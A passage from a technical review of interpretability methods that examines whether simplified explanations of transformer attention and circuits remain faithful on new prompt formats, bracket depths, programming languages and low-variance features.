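To test the simplification, Lieberum and colleagues took two prompts with independently chosen questions. They reduced the first prompt's keys and query to three components, computed the correct letter heads' attention from them, and patched that attention into the model's run on the second prompt. They changed attention only at the last position, because they had fitted the components only to queries at that position and to keys at the labels. If the heads work as described, the patch should move the model towards the first prompt's answer.

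A patch computed from the simplified keys and queries worked exactly as well as one computed from the full keys and queries, even though the simplification discarded between a fifth and a third of the variance. Simplifying the values as well did not substantially change the heads' direct effect on the letter scores.

Lieberum and colleagues thought SVD was less likely than distributed alignment search to find a misleading direction that happens to fit their hypothesis, but more likely to miss a direction that matters.

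### Changing the prompt

Lieberum and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the three directions encode "Nth item in a list". If the hypothesis is right, the simplified attention should keep working whenever the prompt still contains a list of four items, whatever their labels. The test used mutated prompts, which differ from the originals in one chosen respect.

Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the prelude. But when the options were labelled with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, patching in the simplified attention closed only a third to a half of the gap in loss between a model directed to the wrong prompt's answer and one given the right prompt.

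Digits were a different kind of failure. Chinchilla itself did the task poorly with the labels 1 to 4, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute. There was little performance for a simplified model to reproduce, so this result can't count against the SVD. It does count against a fully general "Nth item" feature, since a head that relied on one should also have found the second item in a numbered list. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Lieberum and colleagues also had to reword the prompt to keep each digit a separate token.)

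On mutated prompts, the keys and queries mostly pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but their projections onto the original clusters were shorter, which may explain the mixed results. In the tetrahedron example, halving the lengths of the query and all four keys leaves their directions unchanged but divides the scores by four. B's score is then 0.75 and the others are −0.25, so B's share of the attention falls from 95% to 48%.

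The description "nth item in a list" was therefore partly right, because something in the three directions also applied to other letters. Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations for why it wasn't fully right. The directions may also encode the particular letters A to D, or the feature may be list position but weaker for labels that rarely appear in lists in the training data. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct. The researchers could only partly rule out that the heads use a fixed position in the text, because the two prompts in each patch had different lengths.

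The values were tied much more closely to A, B, C and D than the keys and queries were. A correct letter head uses the value at a label to raise that letter's score, so the value has to identify the letter. The three value directions came only from prompts labelled A to D and may not capture what distinguishes other letters, such as O and E. Lieberum and colleagues left the values intact in the mutation tests because simplified values worked poorly with other labels. The three directions explained a larger share of the variance for values than for keys and queries, although the figure for values includes the average and isn't strictly comparable with the other.

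They also tried to write what the heads do as a few lines of code, calling the keys item numbers and the values token identities. They warn that these names are only approximately right. For example, they would not trust the name "item number" for a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, because it implies that the labels don't matter.

### Other models and other labels

Later studies used open models, so other researchers can repeat the work. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested several with the labels A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. On a simple task in which the prompt already states the answer, most of the models could use all three sets, so Chinchilla's difficulty with digits is not typical.

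Some models still reached the answer differently when the choices were labeled with random letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues converted intermediate hidden states into token probabilities and found that Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. The models switched to the right letters only in a late layer. A simplification fitted to A-to-D prompts would not need to include that switch to match every answer on those prompts.

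Whether list position or letter identity dominates also seems to depend on the model. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, applied PCA to the hidden states at the labels, then shuffled the labels so that a list might begin with C. The hidden states still mainly followed list order in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the PCA results changed substantially in Qwen3-8B, which suggests that position and letter are entangled in that model.

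Wong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states. The classifiers could identify the correct option's position right after the last option, but could identify its letter only close to the answer. Patching the classifier's directions at that earlier point had almost no effect on the output, although the same kind of patch worked at the final token.

### Whether a circuit transfers to other versions of a task

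Lieberum and colleagues tested a handful of changes in one model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked the same question more systematically for circuits, the parts of a model that supposedly perform a task. They used four tasks:

- choosing the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences
- recalling which object is in which box (entity binding)
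- addition
- continuing a repeated sequence

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. For example, some replaced names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and others asked about the first, second or eighth object in a list. For each variant, they used the gradient-based method EAP-IG to find a circuit from 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested the circuit on 200 other prompts. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

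Their faithfulness score is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where *m* is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. In the empty circuit, signals from an altered prompt replace all the normal ones. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0.

To test whether a circuit from variant *i* transfers to variant *j*, Rai and colleagues ran it on *j*'s test prompts and subtracted its score from the score of *j*'s own circuit. To estimate how much difference the choice of test prompts alone would produce, they drew two random resamples of a variant's test set, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each variant's noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these repetitions exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, though one entity-binding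 variant had a floor of 21.9. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. Some shortfalls were large. On prompts asking Qwen to recall the eighth object in a list, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts about the first object scored 0.27. Replacing names with letters was the only change for which circuits failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit from prompts with names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own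 circuit. The circuit from prompts with letters scored 0.60 on prompts with names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

The noise floor understates the uncertainty in the counts because it covers variation in the test prompts but not in the circuits. EAP-IG can find noticeably different circuits in two samples of the same data. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Some of the smaller failures may therefore come from the circuit search rather than the model.

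The score also has no upper limit, and the transfer test treats higher as better. Qwen's circuit from eight-object lists scored 1.98 on two-object lists, almost double the model's own preference for the right answer, and the test counted this as a successful transfer. One of the seven pairs that failed both ways did so partly because a transferred circuit scored 0.96 where the variant's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to 1, the score that would match the model. This problem doesn't affect the name-to-letter failures, because all their scores are below 1.

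Other evidence points to real differences between prompt formats. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit for the whole task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. That claim goes further than Rai and colleagues' results, in which the circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time.

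In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used the SVD of each head's query and key weights to trace the signals that determine where the head attends. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2's circuits depended on the order of the names, while those of another small model, Pythia-160M, depended on details of wording. Heads received different signals in different groups of prompts, so two circuits with the same heads may work differently.

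Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were similar across the examples of a task. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. A circuit of whole components that holds up across prompts may therefore consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything.

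An explanation fitted to one prompt format is therefore best treated as an explanation of that format until someone tests it on others. The changes that will matter are hard to guess, since new letters affected Chinchilla's heads but semicolons did not.

Fitting the explanation to several formats at once doesn't solve the problem either. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the combined circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it scored well because it contained two mechanisms rather than a single one that explained both tasks.

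## Transformers trained on balanced brackets and on computer code

Chinchilla's training data was so large that it is hard to tell which prompts were new to the model. Friedman and colleagues instead trained small transformers on data they controlled, so they knew how each set of test inputs differed from the training data. They simplified the networks and measured how well the simplified versions' predictions agreed with the originals' on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Agreement was usually lower on the unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues call this difference a generalization gap, but "faithfulness gap" describes it better, because the simplified model sometimes generalizes better than the original.

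### A language of nested brackets

The first networks learned to continue strings of balanced brackets of 20 types, with at most 10 brackets open at once. Each closing bracket must match the last bracket still open, so after "([{}" the only closing bracket allowed is "]". *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced bracket languages with a depth limit as a simple model of human grammar, in which clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

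Because of the depth limit, a finite automaton can recognise this language, but it needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, that is about 11 trillion states. Any practical training set covers only a tiny fraction of them, so a network that does well on new strings must use something more compact than a table of states.

The data and scoring come from Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They define a string's structure as its pattern of opening and closing brackets, ignoring the types, so "([])" and "(())" have the same structure. Their training set has 200,000 strings, and their generalization test contains only structures absent from it. They score only closing brackets whose partner is at least ten tokens back, which leaves out the easiest cases. The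 network's answer is the closing bracket it gives the highest probability, so guessing among the closing brackets would be right 5% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues compared the original and simplified models on strings with structures from the training set, strings with new structures, and strings with more than 10 levels of nesting.

### Counting the depth and then matching it

In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) worked out by hand how a transformer can do this task with two layers of attention.

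The first layer counts. Each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, and a head attends equally to all positions so far. At position *i* its output is the average of these values, which is d/i, where *d* is the current depth. After "([{}" the average is 2/4, since two brackets are still open. The rest of the layer converts this number into a direction at the angle

θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

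where D is the depth limit. With D = 10, depth 1 lies at 5.2°, depth 2 at 11.3° and depth 10 at 78.7°.

The second layer looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the last one still open. From position *i*, the score of position *j* is

20D² cos(θ(dᵢ) − θ(dⱼ)) + 2oⱼ + j/n

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and *n* is the length of the string. The first term favours brackets at the same depth, the second favours opening brackets and the third favours recent ones. The table shows the scores from the last position of "([]{}".

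| Position | Bracket | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 2002.2 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 1991.0 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 2000.6 |
| 4 | { | 2 | 1991.4 |
| 5 | } | 1 | 2001.0 |

The round bracket has the highest score, so the next closing bracket must be ")". The cosine between the directions for depths 1 and 2 is 0.994, close to the 1 that two equal depths would give. The method works only because the factor of 20D², here 2,000, turns this small difference into a large one. Each query and key needs only four entries: two for the depth, one for the position and one that marks opening brackets.

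The two-layer model that Friedman and colleagues trained appears to follow the same outline, computing depth first and then attending to a bracket at the matching depth. But a trained network doesn't have to use Yao and colleagues' formula or store depth in two entries.

### Three simplified versions of the second layer

Friedman and colleagues applied their three simplifications (SVD, *k*-means and one-hot attention) only to the second layer's attention. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) found that attention in transformers trained on brackets often resembled a stack, the list of open brackets that a conventional program would keep. This gives one-hot attention some support, because in such a pattern nearly all the attention goes to the last open bracket.

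The four-dimensional SVD version matched the original model almost perfectly on structures seen in training but diverged from it on unseen ones, even though four dimensions are enough for the hand-built solution. The trained network evidently used directions that the four-dimensional approximation leaves out.

The original network still closed brackets correctly at depths 11 and 12, deeper than any string in training, but the eight-dimensional version failed there. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have wrongly predicted that the network fails as soon as nesting exceeds the training limit. This can happen if the leading components leave out a feature that has little variance but that the network relies on, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests.

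Clustering has a further difficulty with new depths. All the cluster centres come from strings nested at most 10 deep, so the simplified model has to treat a query at depth 11 as a member of some group of shallower ones. An SVD projection can at least produce a vector that lies further along a direction than any in the sample. (*k*-means also did poorly on the recurrent bracket networks.)

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, closing more brackets correctly than the original model did on deeply nested strings. Suppose the original gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, which is round, and 30% to each of two square brackets. If the later computation picks the type with the most total attention, the original outputs "]", since the square brackets total 60%. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the round bracket and outputs ")". For this to raise accuracy, the original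 must often give the correct bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over the others.

The rank-8 version therefore understated how well the network handled deep nesting, and the one-hot version overstated it. The one-hot result also rules out overfitting to the 1,000 familiar sequences as the explanation for the gap, because one-hot attention isn't fitted to data.

### Odd and even depths

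Friedman and colleagues explain the errors by whether the depth is odd or even. If *c* of the first *i* brackets are closing brackets, the depth is (i − c) − c = i − 2c, so it is odd at odd positions and even at even positions. A network that has access to a bracket's position can therefore tell whether the depth is odd or even without counting, but the exact depth depends on every bracket so far.

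Suppose a simplified model preserves parity but represents depth only roughly. From depth 11, it will rarely attend to a bracket at depth 10 or 12, but it may well attend to one at depth 9. This mistake usually changes the answer, because two brackets chosen at random have the same type only one time in 20.

Parity also helps explain why a crude approximation can look perfect on simple strings. If a string never goes deeper than 4, the opening brackets of each parity have only two possible depths, 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. A model that represents parity and distinguishes shallow from deep will match them all. In a string that reaches depth 12, each parity has six possible depths, so the model has to distinguish depths more finely.

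### How much of the gap comes from length

An appendix to the study complicates the comparison between seen and unseen structures. The strings with seen structures contain at most 30 tokens. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh sample from the training distribution, and the results resembled those on the long strings with unseen structures.

By the usual definition, a fresh sample from the training distribution is in-distribution. The drop in agreement from seen structures to long unseen ones therefore occurs largely within the training distribution, so a change in the source of the data can't be the main reason for it. The seen-structure set is better described as an unusually easy part of the training distribution.

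This follows from how the strings are generated. Hewitt and colleagues' procedure chooses with equal probability between opening a new bracket and closing the most recent one. If no bracket is open, it chooses between opening one and ending the string, and at the depth limit it has to close one. Among non-empty strings, any particular structure with *n* brackets that never reaches the limit therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ. In a training set of 200,000 strings, we would expect about 49 copies of each such structure with 12 brackets, three with 16, and 0.0002 with 30.

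A long string therefore almost always has a new structure, even when it comes from the same source as the training data. If nothing else limits the length, roughly a quarter of non-empty strings have more than 30 brackets. These strings also contain more of the distant pairs that count towards the score, so they largely determine the result on a fresh sample.

Length can reduce agreement by itself because the right bracket has to compete with more positions. If it leads every other position by a score of *s*, softmax gives it a weight of

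1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−s))

With a lead of 10, the weight is above 0.99 for both 30 and 200 positions. If a simplification halves the lead to 5, the weight falls to 0.84 with 30 positions and 0.43 with 200, so a loss of precision that is harmless in a short string can change the answer in a long one.

The earlier bound of 0.3% for a thousand matching samples doesn't apply here, because strings with seen structures are not a random sample of the training distribution. A researcher who tested only on these strings could be badly wrong about ordinary training data, even though both come from the same source.

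The test on deeper nesting is better evidence of a problem with new kinds of input, because no training string goes beyond depth 10. The difficulty of the strings can't fully explain why the rank-8 model failed at depths 11 and 12, since the original model succeeded there. But deeper strings tend to be longer, so isolating the effect of depth would require comparing strings of equal length on either side of the depth limit.

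Testing on longer strings can also introduce positions that were absent from training. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. Networks that learned a separate vector for each position failed to generalize, because training had never updated the vectors for the later positions. Networks that received position *i* as a single number proportional to *i* remained almost perfect. A test on longer strings may therefore measure how a network handles new positions as well as new structures.

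### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers on a more natural task, predicting the next character in Java functions. They tested the simplified versions on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

Deeper nesting caused no gap for code, although depth was the hardest test for brackets. This may be because code has only a few types of bracket and most characters depend on the current word or line, so fewer predictions depend on the exact depth.

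The new programming languages did cause a gap, and one attention head, which helps the network copy words that have already appeared, shows where it came from. For example, if a function defines a variable called "total" and later contains "tot", a copying head can attend to the earlier word and raise the probability of "a". When Friedman and colleagues simplified this head, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

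Copying may not carry over easily from Java to PHP, even though the rule "find the earlier occurrence and repeat what followed" is the same in every language. The head recognises the earlier occurrence from its keys and queries, and the SVD keeps the directions that vary most in Java code. Those directions may be less useful for telling apart the words of a PHP function.

Even in Java, the language it came from, the simplified model disagreed with the original on a quarter of these predictions, which an average over all characters could easily hide. Suppose repeated words account for 20% of the characters and agreement on everything else is 99%. Overall agreement would then be 94.2% in Java, and 91.4% in a language where agreement on repeated words is 61%. A drop of 14 percentage points in one kind of prediction would lower the average by less than three. It therefore makes sense to divide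 the test inputs by what the network has to do, as well as by where they come from.

The evidence for the faithfulness gap comes from small transformers trained on a few tasks. Besides brackets and code, Friedman and colleagues used SCAN, an artificial benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They conclude that their results raise questions about how reliably interpretations based on tools such as SVD predict behaviour in new situations. They don't estimate how often such interpretations fail in larger models. The gap also doesn't appear with every change of input, as the result for deeper Java shows.

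### Simplified models that do better than the original

A simplified model can generalize better than the original network without representing its algorithm faithfully. In the bracket network, one-hot attention implements a cleaner version of depth matching, but it removes noise that is part of the network and causes its mistakes on deep strings. A researcher who wants to predict those mistakes would do worse with the cleaner version.

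The same problem arises when researchers judge circuits by their accuracy. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that are stable when the data change, and tests it on networks including the image classifier ResNet-101. On familiar ImageNet photographs, the full network had an accuracy of 0.78. A circuit found by a standard method reached 0.83 at 70% of the network's size, and a certified circuit reached 0.95 at 34%.

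On at least 17% of the photographs, the certified circuit must be right where the full network is wrong, so the two agree on at most 83%, however accurate the circuit is. The paper also tests whether circuits stay accurate on shifted data. That test is useful to anyone who wants to use the circuit in place of the network, but it doesn't measure whether the two change in the same way.

Barez and colleagues discuss a related danger in safety research, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers often study a more interpretable stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may contain features and circuits that the original model lacks. Barez and colleagues argue that finding no circuits for deception in such a stand-in would show only that the researchers hadn't found the mechanism there, which is far from a useful guarantee about the original. One-hot attention is a small example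 of a stand-in that lacks one of the original's faults.

One remedy they suggest is interchange intervention training. Researchers patch corresponding internal values in the stand-in and the original, compare the effects, and train the stand-in until the effects match. This would penalise a stand-in that reaches the right answer through a different process. The result still depends on which inputs the researchers use for the patches, so a stand-in trained on shallow brackets might be no better at depth 12.

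### Other solutions to the bracket task

Simplifying attention to one-hot only makes sense if the network concentrates its attention mostly on one position. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that many networks that perform well on balanced brackets don't do this. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can generate balanced brackets of any length while paying equal attention to every earlier position.

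In such a network, matching brackets cancel. For instance, each bracket could contribute a vector that depends on its type and depth, with a closing bracket contributing the negative of its partner's vector. After "([{}" the two curly brackets cancel, and the average contains only the round bracket at depth 1 and the square bracket at depth 2. The MLP can then find the deepest remaining bracket. The attention pattern contains no information about the brackets, and one-hot attention would break the computation by discarding every position except one.

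Wen and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, then under mild conditions a network that predicts perfectly at every length must have this balance. Otherwise, the contribution of matched pairs would grow without limit and outweigh that of the brackets still open. Concentrated attention is one of many ways to achieve the balance.

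Ordinary training produces these other solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on brackets of two types, nested up to depth 4, in strings of fewer than 28 tokens. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not have the stack-like attention that Ebrahimi and colleagues had described. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns on the same string was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received position information, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

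When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to a simple encoding of type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends heavily on the design. Their language is also much simpler than the one with 20 types. Still, Friedman and colleagues' results for one-hot attention may not carry over to another bracket network, even one with the same accuracy. A researcher has to check that the network concentrates its attention, and then that it still does so on the new inputs.

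### Predicting behaviour on unseen strings

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Friedman and colleagues' study. The closest later work is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues asked whether observing a network's internals only on familiar inputs can show what it will do on others. They didn't build simplified models, but their answer bears on whether the approach can work.

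Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single type of bracket. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also be properly nested. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave different answers. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like the training data, but on the test strings they split into groups that followed one rule or the other.

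Li and colleagues then looked for heads whose attention at the end of a familiar string separated positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings, where the heads kept the same attention pattern about 77% of the time.

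This is more encouraging than the bracket results of Friedman and colleagues, because an observation on familiar data did predict behaviour on new data. But the prediction is statistical and concerns which of a few rules a network will follow, so it doesn't identify the individual strings the network will get wrong. Li and colleagues could also check the prediction against hundreds of networks with known behaviour, which nobody can do for a single large language model.

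The presence of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but in the intervention experiments, removing some of them made the networks follow it more, so those heads had been suppressing the rule. Removing a head had an effect on familiar strings that correlated only weakly with its effect on the test strings. A researcher who ranked heads by their importance on familiar data, and simplified the ones that seemed not to matter, could therefore easily have changed the network's behaviour on other data.

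One small group of networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this in training, because it misclassifies half of the invalid training strings. These networks all had one layer and had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network. Other one-layer networks often passed through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, a simplified model without the leftover part could match the network on every familiar string and still mispredict its behavior on the test strings.

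## Networks trained on an easy feature and a hard feature

The eight-dimensional version of the bracket network failed on deep strings, perhaps because it had lost a small component that the original needed. Nobody knew in advance which features that network's components carried. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoided this uncertainty by training networks to report two features they had chosen, one easy and one hard, of the same input. They then measured how much of the hidden states' variance each feature accounted for.

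### Two features with the same role

The first network was an MLP with four hidden layers. Its input was a list of 0s and 1s, and it had two outputs:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy output copied one digit. The hard output was 1 if the sum of four other digits was odd, so changing any one of them changed the answer, and knowing only three of them didn't help predict it. The remaining digits were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network got both right on all held-out inputs.

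Lampinen, Chan and Hermann examined the last hidden layer, which has 64 entries. Each output is a weighted sum of those entries, converted into a probability. The network has already computed both features by this layer, and only has to output them. This takes the same kind of step for each, so in that sense the features play the same role.

The variance explained by a feature is the share of the hidden states' variance that is predictable from the feature's value alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. If a feature has two equally common values, and the average hidden states for those values are a distance D apart, the feature accounts for a variance of D²/4. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the two averages are about 3.2 times as far apart for the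 easy feature as for the hard one.

A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each cluster. The hard feature appeared only in the third component. PCA orders components by variance, so any direction with more variance than the hard feature's comes before it, even if neither output uses that direction. In networks with two, three and four easy features, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. Someone who saw just the usual two-dimensional plot would think the network only copied a digit.

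The same thing happened when Lampinen, Chan and Hermann ran a simplified model. When they kept two components, one network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. When they instead removed the leading components and kept the rest, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

### Difficulty, learning order and frequency

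The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. Even before training, a linear classifier could read it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while the network was learning the hard feature.

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more variance. Another cause of the gap is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it could compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "at least one, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate results, which may remain in the hidden state and differ from the final answer. The researchers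 therefore counted all the variance predictable from the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z. With this measure, the gap disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but a gap remained in networks that had learned both features together.

In another experiment, one easy and one hard feature had the value 1 in half of the inputs, and a second pair had it in only 10%. The rarer features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann point out that common features get more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. Part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature with the value 1 in a fraction *p* of inputs contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D², which is 0.25D² for the common features and 0.09D² for the rare ones. A rare feature would explain only 36% as much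 variance even if the network kept its two groups as far apart as a common feature's.

The bias towards easy features is common but has exceptions. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, some fully trained MLPs slightly favoured the hard feature. In transformers that classified strings of brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in one part of the network, and the type of the first bracket explained the most in another. No standard correction would work for all these networks.

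### Size times sensitivity

A short calculation shows why a component's variance is a poor measure of its importance. Let f(h) be one of the network's output scores for the hidden state *h*, and let *g* be its gradient, the vector of rates at which the score changes with each entry of *h*. Dropping the component with direction v_i removes z_i v_i from *h*, where z_i = v_i·(h − m) and *m* is the average hidden state. To first order, the score changes by

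f(h) − f(h − z_i v_i) ≈ z_i × (g·v_i)

The first factor is the component's size for this input, and the second is the output's sensitivity to it. If the sensitivity is about the same for every input, the average squared change is

λ_i × (g·v_i)²

where λ_i is the variance along the component. PCA ranks components by λ_i and ignores the second factor. A component with a tenth of another's variance has just as much effect if the output is 3.2 times as sensitive to it.

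The approximation is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, as it is here after the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, dropping a large component can move the hidden state far enough to change the sensitivity.

For a numerical case, suppose that a hidden state has three principal components that vary independently, each taking two equally common values.

| Component | Values | Variance | Easy score's sensitivity | Hard score's sensitivity |
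|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10 | 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | ±5 | 25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | ±3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The sign of each score gives the network's answer. The second component changes the hard score by +1 or −1 and the third changes it by +6 or −6, so the third always determines the hard answer. PCA with two components keeps the first two, which account for 93% of the variance. The hard score is then +1 or −1, depending only on the second component, and half of the hard answers are wrong. Keeping the first and third components instead retains only 81% of the variance but preserves every answer to both questions.

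Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found this kind of difference in sensitivity in a trained network. They took the difference between the average hidden states with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to individual hidden states. They could reverse every answer about one feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature required a smaller change.

Language models also have important directions with little variance. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the direction that raises the score of the model's predicted next token was nearly orthogonal to the main principal components. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a direction fitted to separate true from false statements held about 1% of the variance on one task, while the highest-variance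 direction orthogonal to it held 33%. PCA would therefore rank the truth direction low, though the variance figure alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Similarity measures and missing components

Researchers often use a single score to compare two sets of hidden states, such as those of two networks. One of the most popular is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

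The rows of X and Y are the centred hidden states for the same inputs, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

If Y is a copy of X with some principal components removed, the formula reduces to

CKA = √(sum of λ_i² over the kept components / sum of λ_i² over all components)

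Because the variances are squared, a component with a tenth of another's variance counts for a hundredth as much. In the three-component example, CKA is 0.996 for the version that gets half the hard answers wrong and 0.970 for the version that gets them all right.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested how much this matters in BERT, a language model whose hidden states have 768 entries. They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a new linear classifier to tell from the hidden states whether a sentence expressed positive or negative sentiment. The classifier's accuracy, called probing accuracy, began at 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

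Ding and colleagues compared CKA with two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining squared distance. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one from each set, whose values correlate as strongly as possible, and takes a weighted average of the correlations. For each measure, they counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

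| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 components remained, by which point the classifier had lost most of its advantage over guessing. Probing accuracy measures what a new classifier can extract, which may differ from what BERT uses, so the test shows a loss of information but not necessarily a change in BERT's behaviour.

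PWCCA did best here but has the opposite weakness. Canonical correlations don't depend on how large each direction is, so noise in tiny components can affect the result heavily. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting points were less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes was a reasonable compromise in most of the tests. But when Y is X with components removed and both have the same overall scale, the Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√(variance explained), so it also doesn't account for sensitivity.

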